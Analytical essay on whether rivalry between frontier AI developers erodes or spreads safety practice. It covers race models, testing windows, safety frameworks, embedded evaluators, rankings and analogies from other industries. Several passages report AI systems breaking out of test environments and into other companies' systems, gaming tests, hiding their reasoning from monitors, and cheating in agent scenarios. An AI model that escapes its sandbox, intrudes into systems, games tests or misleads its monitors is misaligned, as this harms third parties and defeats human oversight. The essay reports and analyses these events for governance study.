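Let α be 0.5 and β be 0.3, which keeps the difference at 0.2. The cutoffs are then 0.1 and 0.25.

| Yearly hazard, h | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 5 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing |

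When the hazard of disaster is 0.15 or 0.2, each developer would earn more if both slowed down, but a developer that slows down against a rival that always races just loses its position. Above 0.25, disaster is likely enough that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against such a rival.

The range in which the two can get stuck is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it is wider when a rival's progress does more damage to a developer's profits. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. At *g* = 0.75 they would be 0.05 and 0.125.

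This suggests a limit to what a merger could do. If the two developers merged and the merged company earned what they had earned together, it would make the same comparison between 5 and 1/(*h* + 0.1), so it would still prefer racing to pacing at hazards below 0.1. The merger would help at hazards between 0.1 and 0.25, where two separate developers might race even though both would do better by pacing.

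### Whether a leader uses its lead

People who favour consolidation expect a developer with a wide lead to be more careful. Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports this view, since the leader can use up its whole lead on safety and still win.

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas can give the opposite result. In their pacing equilibrium, a leader on the safety threshold slows down, the follower races until it catches up, and then both pace. The leader benefits because its rival eventually slows too, but only after catching up, and the leader's profits fall as its lead shrinks. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, the leader should slow down only if its lead is less than about 11 months of full-speed work. A leader further ahead does better by racing permanently. At a hazard above 0.25, the leader slows down however large its lead.

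The two models give different results because a larger lead is worth more in only one of them. Armstrong and colleagues' race has a finish line, so a narrow win is worth as much as a wide one. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, and a larger lead earns more profit every year. Frontier developers currently make money from whatever model is best this quarter, which looks more like the second kind of race. Askell and colleagues also thought AI development might take this form. They cited work on endless research races in which a company with a larger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, so economists don't agree on this case either.

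A little experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

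The researchers predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, but found no significant difference. They then looked for other patterns among 338 players. The most reliable was that people chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead, but the effect of being ahead was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). This is weak evidence that leaders are more careful, and the players were not companies with investors to satisfy.

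### Hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers that keep their newest models secret for a time before releasing them. A developer that breaks an agreed pace can then race until its rival notices. If the delay is a year and *g* is 0.5, the developer gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work.

Hiding models matters only when both racing and pacing are possible equilibria. Pacing fails with any delay when the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can last with any delay when the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest delay that allows pacing is about four months at a hazard of 0.11 and 22 months at 0.15.

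In Fudenberg and Koh's model, knowing more about a rival makes the race safer, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it usually makes the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams use the knowledge to decide how much safety to give up, and then the race ends. Fudenberg and Koh's developers can respond when a rival speeds up by speeding up too, so a developer has less reason to speed up if it expects its rival to notice.

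Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, argued that outside testing before release is not enough. After examining OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from monitoring, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems. So far such access has mostly been brief. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), one METR evaluator worked inside Anthropic for three weeks. Anthropic has since promised ongoing access, which would reveal changes of pace much sooner.

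The gap between public and internal models seems to be large. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely. Rivals who judge each other by public releases may therefore have a very outdated view of each other's capabilities.

### What the models assume

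All these formal models assume that a disaster ruins every developer equally. A developer that takes more care therefore also protects its rivals, but it has no reason to count that benefit. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) concludes that the threat of shared ruin may not slow developers at all. If a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, a developer faces the same danger whether or not it waits. Tan argues that the race stops only if the developer itself has to pay for the damage, and calculates how large that private liability must be. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because developers in their model can persuade a rival to slow down by slowing down themselves.

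Developers would bear most of the cost of many real harms they cause, through lawsuits and lost customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead to plenty of safety work on many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It finds that developers neglect research on rare catastrophes, whose full damage they could never pay for. The race models are therefore a better guide to catastrophic risks than to everyday faults.

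Fudenberg and Koh also assume a fixed speed of safety progress, and Gan assumes that a fixed share of computing power goes to safety. We therefore can't use either model to test whether richer developers would do more safety research, a claim that makes up a large part of the case for consolidation. If a merger raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk at which pacing becomes worthwhile would fall by half. If the merged company spent the savings on a bigger model instead, *g* would not change.

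Developers also need some advantage from coming first to have a reason to race. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that followers sometimes do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If fast followers copy a frontier model within months, releasing it a few weeks early brings less advantage, so developers have less reason to hurry. But a leader that expects to be copied may hurry to earn back its investment before that happens.

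Finally, the formal models leave out customers who pay more for a safer product, and the basic versions also leave out regulators. In 2019, Askell and colleagues thought that regulation, liability and customers kept drug companies, which also profit from speed, from racing to the bottom on safety, but they expected all three to be weaker for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found that developers have less reason to prevent harm when it is spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

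The US government has since become more involved. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that later that month OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models after an export control order. Rivalry alone would not have led either company to take these steps.

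### Testing times and releases in 2025 and 2026

If rivalry reduces safety work, we would expect closely matched developers to spend less time on testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for later models. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

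The dates for outside testers are firmer. Most of those below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen that collects them from developers' and testers' reports.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks from first version to release |
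| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

One week is a short time to test a frontier model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that with three weeks or less, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Short testing periods also suit developers with a release date to meet.

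These times fit the race models, but they also fit other explanations. OpenAI's outside testers seem to have had less time with each new release, but they were different organisations testing for different things. Anthropic gave its testers about a week throughout, although it presents itself as the more cautious company. Part of the drop since GPT-4 may reflect faster testing methods and smaller updates that need less testing. The table also leaves out the developers' own tests. Every model in it came out while the leading developers were close together, so it can't show whether a developer with a wide lead would have waited longer.

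Anthropic's safety framework offers more direct evidence of how a company's lead affects its caution. The 2023 version committed the company to halting work on a model that crossed certain risk thresholds. Anthropic changed this in February 2026, and City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that the company would no longer pause if a competitor had already released a similar model or if it believed it was not in the lead. Anthropic blamed the speed of AI progress and the lack of federal regulation. In effect, it made its caution about releases depend on its lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' formula. But a company's stated policy is weaker evidence than its actions, and outsiders can't easily check who leads if the best models are secret.

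Two months later Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to approved security partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Being ahead of rivals may have made this easier, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.5-Cyber in the same way at about the same time. Both companies may have feared the damage their models could do or the government's reaction.

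OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is harder to explain as a simple race to the bottom. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks to improve its security and monitoring, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Meta was speeding up at the time. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, an observer would also see a leader pause while a follower races. However, the account of the pause came from OpenAI itself, and two weeks is short compared with the several months that separate leaders from followers.

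## How rivalry can produce governance methods

Rivalry does not always reduce safety work. Anthropic's founders started the company partly to set off a race to the top. All seven had worked at OpenAI, and they believed they could lead on safety only by building advanced models themselves, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023).

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei expects good practice to spread through publication as well as recruitment. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry. He thinks the race to the top works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for one that is behind. The blogger thezvi responds that if Anthropic could improve rivals' practices from second place, it would not need to push the frontier forward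 to do so, and that rivals copy its speed as well as its safety work.

### Customers who pay for safety

Some of the harm from an unsafe model falls on the companies that build products with it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. That would damage the agency's reputation, so it will pay for a safer chatbot.

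In the paper's model, one AI developer sells access to several companies that compete with each other. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each company then bargains with it over a fee, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell. Training makes accidents rarer, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. The total safety training behind each company's product comes to

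k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here *b* is the cost of accidents without extra training, λ is the price of a unit of training, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. *A* is the profit a company loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. If the developer's own training exceeds *k*, the companies add none.

Competition affects safety through *A*. When a company makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it takes sales from the others. It counts those sales as a gain, but the group as a whole gains nothing from them, so each company invests more in safety than the group would jointly choose. With *m* companies whose products are similar to a degree γ, between 0 and 1, *A* is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times what it would be if they decided together.

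More competitors also mean fewer sales and less profit for each company, so each gains less from lowering the cost of a sale. The two effects oppose each other, as the formulas show with β = 1 and γ = 0.5 (amounts are in arbitrary units).

| Competing companies | Safety training behind each product | What the companies would jointly choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 65 | 57 |
| 5 | 54 | 35 |
| 10 | 44 | 22 |

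With ten companies, each invests twice as much as the companies would choose together, but a third less than it would with only one rival. A customer who cares about accidents would rather buy in a market with two companies than in one with ten, at least until the developer's own training takes over. That training serves every company at once, so it becomes more worthwhile the more companies there are.

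The developer may still do too little training, because it earns a return on safety only through its fees, and bargaining leaves it with only part of what the training is worth to customers. Suppose customers pay a flat subscription, the developer keeps half of the gain, and the training's value to customers is proportional to the square root of its amount. The developer then does a quarter of the training that it and its customers would choose together.

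The competitors in this model are the AI developer's customers, not rival developers. An appendix extends the model to several developers, and safety investment stays the same. Customers can threaten to switch developers, which lowers their fees but doesn't change how much they value extra safety. By this reasoning, a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise prices and leave safety investment unchanged. The result depends on switching being difficult, because price competition would otherwise eliminate the developers' earnings.

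Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency has no particular reason to pay for tests of whether its chatbot's model could help someone build a biological weapon, so customers probably push developers to work mostly on faults that cost them money.

### Staff who choose employers by safety

Amodei's main evidence for the race to the top is his account of recruits telling the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says this works "almost without fail", but he does not name a practice that spread this way or a rival that adopted one.

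thezvi likes the mechanism but suspects that it sends a distorted signal. Anthropic hires people who fit its culture, so applicants have a reason to praise its safety practices whatever drew them there. Rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care. That would usually do good, as thezvi concedes, but it would make the effect fragile, because a rival that learned the truth could stop bothering.

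There is little independent evidence about hiring, but more about what staff do once hired. OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September 2026 after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In that case, staff affected a release without anyone moving to a competitor.

Two months later the news site Axios published the report on employees' fears mentioned in the previous section, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two technical worries. One is that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, can teach them to game the tests. The other is that the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people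 monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes one researcher as saying of models smarter than people, "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

These fears complicate Amodei's account because they appeared at both companies. Staff can reward the more careful employer only if they can tell which one it is, and even at Anthropic, despite its reputation, employees worried that executives would put profit first. But people who speak up have more influence when they could easily work elsewhere, and Anthropic exists because people left OpenAI. A merger of the two would remove one of the few places where a researcher who objects to one frontier developer can continue frontier safety work.

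### Safety frameworks

The spread of safety frameworks is the best-documented case of developers copying one another. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. The other leading companies followed.

| Date | Developer | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First framework, with a promise to define each level of risk before reaching the one below it |
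| December 2023 | OpenAI | First version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google | First version of its Frontier Safety Framework |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Revision that turns risk levels into sets of safety measures |
| February 2025 | Meta, xAI | First framework from Meta, draft from xAI |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Revision that allows changes if a rival releases a dangerous model |
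| May 2025 | Anthropic | Release of Claude Opus 4 under its third level without the full definition of the fourth promised in 2023 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | End of its unconditional promise to halt work on models that cross certain thresholds |

Imitation seems to explain only part of why companies published safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google published theirs before any government deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month. Anthropic's example may therefore have prompted its two closest rivals to publish, but the slower companies seem to have needed a promise to governments.

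The promises have grown weaker. When Obsolete asked about the missing definition in May 2025, an Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The company later added that its framework did set thresholds for the fourth level, but these lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the 2023 text had promised. The framework still had some effect. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger Anthropic's third level of protection, after testers found that it might help novices build biological weapons.

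Several frameworks also let a developer relax its rules if a rival doesn't follow similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google's February 2025 framework made the company's adoption of its own measures depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 framework also allowed lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Its February 2026 revision went further by tying pauses to whether Anthropic was in the lead.

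Such clauses are reasonable for a single company, because holding back a dangerous model protects few people if a similar one is already on the market. But when every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. The risk grows with the number of rivals. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance each year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that a developer's clause applies is then 10% with one rival, 34% with four and 61% with nine. This is a better argument for consolidation than anything in Tsoy's model, though it assumes that the rivals act independently and that nobody punishes a rival for such a release.

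In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during training and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said afterwards that the frameworks had been good for their time but covered the release of finished models and not their development, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI now prepares an explicit safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, before any round of reinforcement learning that it expects to raise capabilities sharply.

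California's SB 53 has made part of the practice law by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply, in addition to its own framework, and takes this as a sign that companies will write one version for the law and another that they actually use.

### Embedded evaluators

Developers let outsiders test models before 2026, but on narrower terms. OpenAI says in its account of external testing that it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR, a nonprofit, brought the four rivals into the same arrangement at once, and none had to go first. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning,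 and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public details it could publish.

Amodei went further on 12 September 2026, when he committed Anthropic to giving evaluators employee-like access. Altman replied the same day that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same", quoted in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Rivals have seldom copied a safety promise so quickly. Concern about staff or reputation may have motivated OpenAI, but it was also under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

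The terms took longer to settle. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and the biosecurity group SecureBio in the lowest. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

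OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to work covertly against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

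| Assessor | Size and length | Access | Right to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of one chapter of a risk report | Limited to the review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
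| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance | Will publish its findings |

OpenAI's version is weaker than what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, according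 to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Under its terms, Apollo can also publish something an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential. Apollo has better publication rights at OpenAI than SecureBio has at Anthropic, so the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic depends partly on which evaluators one compares.

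METR's first report after it joined Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how rivalry can restrict a practice that rivalry helped to spread. The report examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Without close rivals, Anthropic would not have had that reason, though it might have found others. Because of the redactions, readers must take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

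Outside reviewers have still found things that a company's own reports would not have shown. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of AI automating its own research, and expected the company to revise its public report in response. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

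### Public rankings

Rankings could make a race to the top more visible, because a company can't gain a reputation for care unless people can compare it with others. Three sets of measurements cover most frontier developers, and each measures something different.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, the models themselves and their use. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the researchers made the indicators harder. The rise from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 is better evidence that rankings encourage disclosure, because companies gave the researchers information they had not published before.

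The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Some of the evidence comes from questionnaires that the companies fill in. OpenAI, for example, reported giving outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates (Future of Life Institute, 2025). No company earned more than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people.

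Gray Swan, a security start-up, measures behaviour. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of December 2026 records how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios.

| Developer | Transparency Index, out of 100 | Safety Index grade | Runs in which the model cheated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google | 41 | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
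| OpenAI | 35 | C+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Meta | 31 | D | Not in the published results cited here |
| xAI | 14 | D | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The five frontier developers averaged 33 on transparency, against 45 for the other eight companies. IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 (66) scored highest. All three sell mainly to businesses, and none competes at the frontier. This could be because business customers reward disclosure or because close rivals hide things from each other, but thirteen companies are too few to separate the two explanations.

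Scores on the Safety Index fall into two groups, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google well ahead of Meta and xAI. The scores should converge if rankings were pushing the lower-scoring companies to improve. The companies near the top may be competing with each other on safety while the rest largely are not.

Google's two results show why a single grade per company can mislead. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Any governance method that made Neon more reliable either came too late for Flash or was not applied to it, and customers use both. Customers notice cheating, so market pressure should work fairly well against it, yet cheating rates still varied enormously between models. METR's October review is a reason for similar caution about Anthropic, whose good grade partly reflects its willingness to publish the reports that METR found inadequate.

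### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

A developer gives up less by publishing a framework than by holding back a model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

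Anthropic also held back general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited internal use of another during testing. It will try a 14-day wait before using newly trained models to help develop more powerful ones. Amodei said he would extend the training delay if he was not satisfied by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

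The timing made the decision costly. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days earlier, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put its value at about $1.3 trillion, down from $2 trillion on the first day. Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world.

The delay set Anthropic back less than it might seem. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and that model still led the public rankings at the end of the month. Pre-training affects products released much later, and smaller research projects continued. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. His own essay is the only evidence for most of this, although METR's staff inside the company can check it.

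OpenAI responded to Anthropic's announcement within hours. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, which society could loosen as safety improved, and said that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that they also said OpenAI would publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite its commercial sensitivity. This commitment is a real gain in disclosure but does not match Anthropic's delay, and the coverage of Anthropic's announcement names no other developer that postponed training in response.

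Five days is too short to judge whether rivals will follow. Earlier events suggest that OpenAI may have gone first. It paused some reinforcement learning in August while its largest planned run was on hold, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by November. Anthropic may therefore have delayed in response to OpenAI, or both companies may have been reacting to the same events.

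KTVU reports that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in July, Meta in August and Google in September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Of the four, only OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they were slowing training. The leaders of Google DeepMind and xAI had endorsed Amodei's September call for a slower pace. Such broad agreement was a good opportunity for a race to the top, but IBTimes Australia noted that all the companies, including Anthropic, kept launching products in October.

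Developers copy the governance practices they can see. A framework or an evaluator programme is public, so staff, customers and journalists can ask a rival why it has none. But outsiders cannot see when a company would otherwise have started a training run, so a rival gets little credit for matching a delay or blame for ignoring one. OpenAI raised a version of this problem in its reply to Amodei, saying that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers met comparable standards.

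## What other industries show about competition and safety

The leading AI developers have been close rivals for only about two years. Economists have used much longer records from other industries to measure how growing competition affects safety. Rivalry seems to have made some companies more careful and others less so, depending largely on what the paying customer wants.

### Car emissions tests

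New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to do the testing. Owners of polluting cars want to pass anyway. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether test sites with more rivals nearby were more lenient, using 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at more than 11,000 garages and other sites.

The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages have to compete on something else. Leniency is profitable because owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and garages earn far more from repairs than from tests. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost its owner over $2,200 a year in servicing and repairs.

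Each extra test site within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which differences between cars and neighbourhoods the researchers controlled for. Only 7% of cars fail, so even the smallest estimate means that with one more rival nearby, about one in 100 cars that would have failed passes instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until about the sixth rival. New garages responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones.

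Cheating is the most likely explanation, although the researchers inferred it from pass rates, and cars in busy neighbourhoods might be in better condition. The 442 sites that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on pass rates for cars from model year 2001 onwards, whose tests are harder to manipulate, or for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

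### Credit ratings

A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. The company wants a high rating, while investors want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how the two older agencies responded.

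When Fitch's share of an industry rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies rated about one firm in five a step higher. The estimate falls to one in nine when the researchers compare each firm only with itself over time. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms that S&P considered speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it considered safe where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

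Becker and Milbourn think the cause was that competition made a reputation for accuracy less valuable. An agency that disappoints a client with an accurate rating today builds a reputation that brings in business later, but it gains less if rivals will take much of that business. Mistakes also take a long time to show, because agencies first rate many bonds 10 or even 20 years before they mature.

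Fitch may, however, have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found that its growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or borrowing, but this did not rule out the possibility. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, added a further control for this problem and found no sign that Fitch's growth inflated ratings. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, the older agencies rated government bonds higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to inflate ratings.

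### English hospitals

English hospitals also work at fixed prices, but their patients have good reason to want high-quality care. Before 2006, family doctors generally sent patients to the local hospital, and public purchasers negotiated the price. From January 2006, doctors had to offer each patient a choice of five hospitals, and the government set the price of almost every treatment. A hospital could therefore earn more only by attracting more patients.

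*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared hospitals in 2003 and 2007. The reform applied everywhere but mattered most where patients had several hospitals within reach. The researchers measured local competition with an index that adds up the squares of the hospitals' percentage shares of local patients. An area served by one hospital scores 10,000, and an area served by five equal hospitals scores 2,000.

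After the reform, a 10% lower concentration index was associated with 2.46% fewer deaths among heart attack patients, about a third of a percentage point off the average death rate of 13.2%. If two of five equal hospitals merged, the index would rise from 2,000 to 2,800, and the same estimate implies about 9% more of these deaths. Hospitals facing more competition also sent patients home slightly sooner and spent no more. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports that in the published version, heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least.

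Hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities, where other things might have changed as well. To test for this, the researchers repeated the comparison for 2001 and 2003, before the reform, and found no effect. A harder problem is that the reform introduced patient choice, fixed prices and more financial freedom for some hospitals within a few years, so it is difficult to credit competition alone.

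### Banks and airlines

A bank's licence to operate, or charter, is worth more when the bank has few competitors, because it can expect steady profits. Its owners have a reason to be careful, since they would lose those profits if the bank failed. Deposit insurance encourages them to take risks, because depositors get their money back whatever happens, and if the insurer charges every bank the same rate, a risky bank pays no more than a safe one.

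Suppose a bank can make safe loans that earn 10, or risky loans that earn 30 half the time and bankrupt it the other half. A deposit insurer repays depositors after a bankruptcy, so the owners expect 15 from the risky loans and prefer them. If bankruptcy also costs the owners a charter worth 12, the risky loans are worth 15 − 12/2 = 9, and the owners choose the safe ones. If competition then cuts the charter's value to 6, the risky loans are worth 15 − 6/2 = 12, and the owners prefer them again.

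Keeley (1990) tested this idea in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* as an explanation for American banks' trouble in the early 1980s. An earlier version under the same title (1988) used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Charter values fell sharply in the 1970s and recovered only partly, and Keeley found that banks took more risk as their charters lost value.

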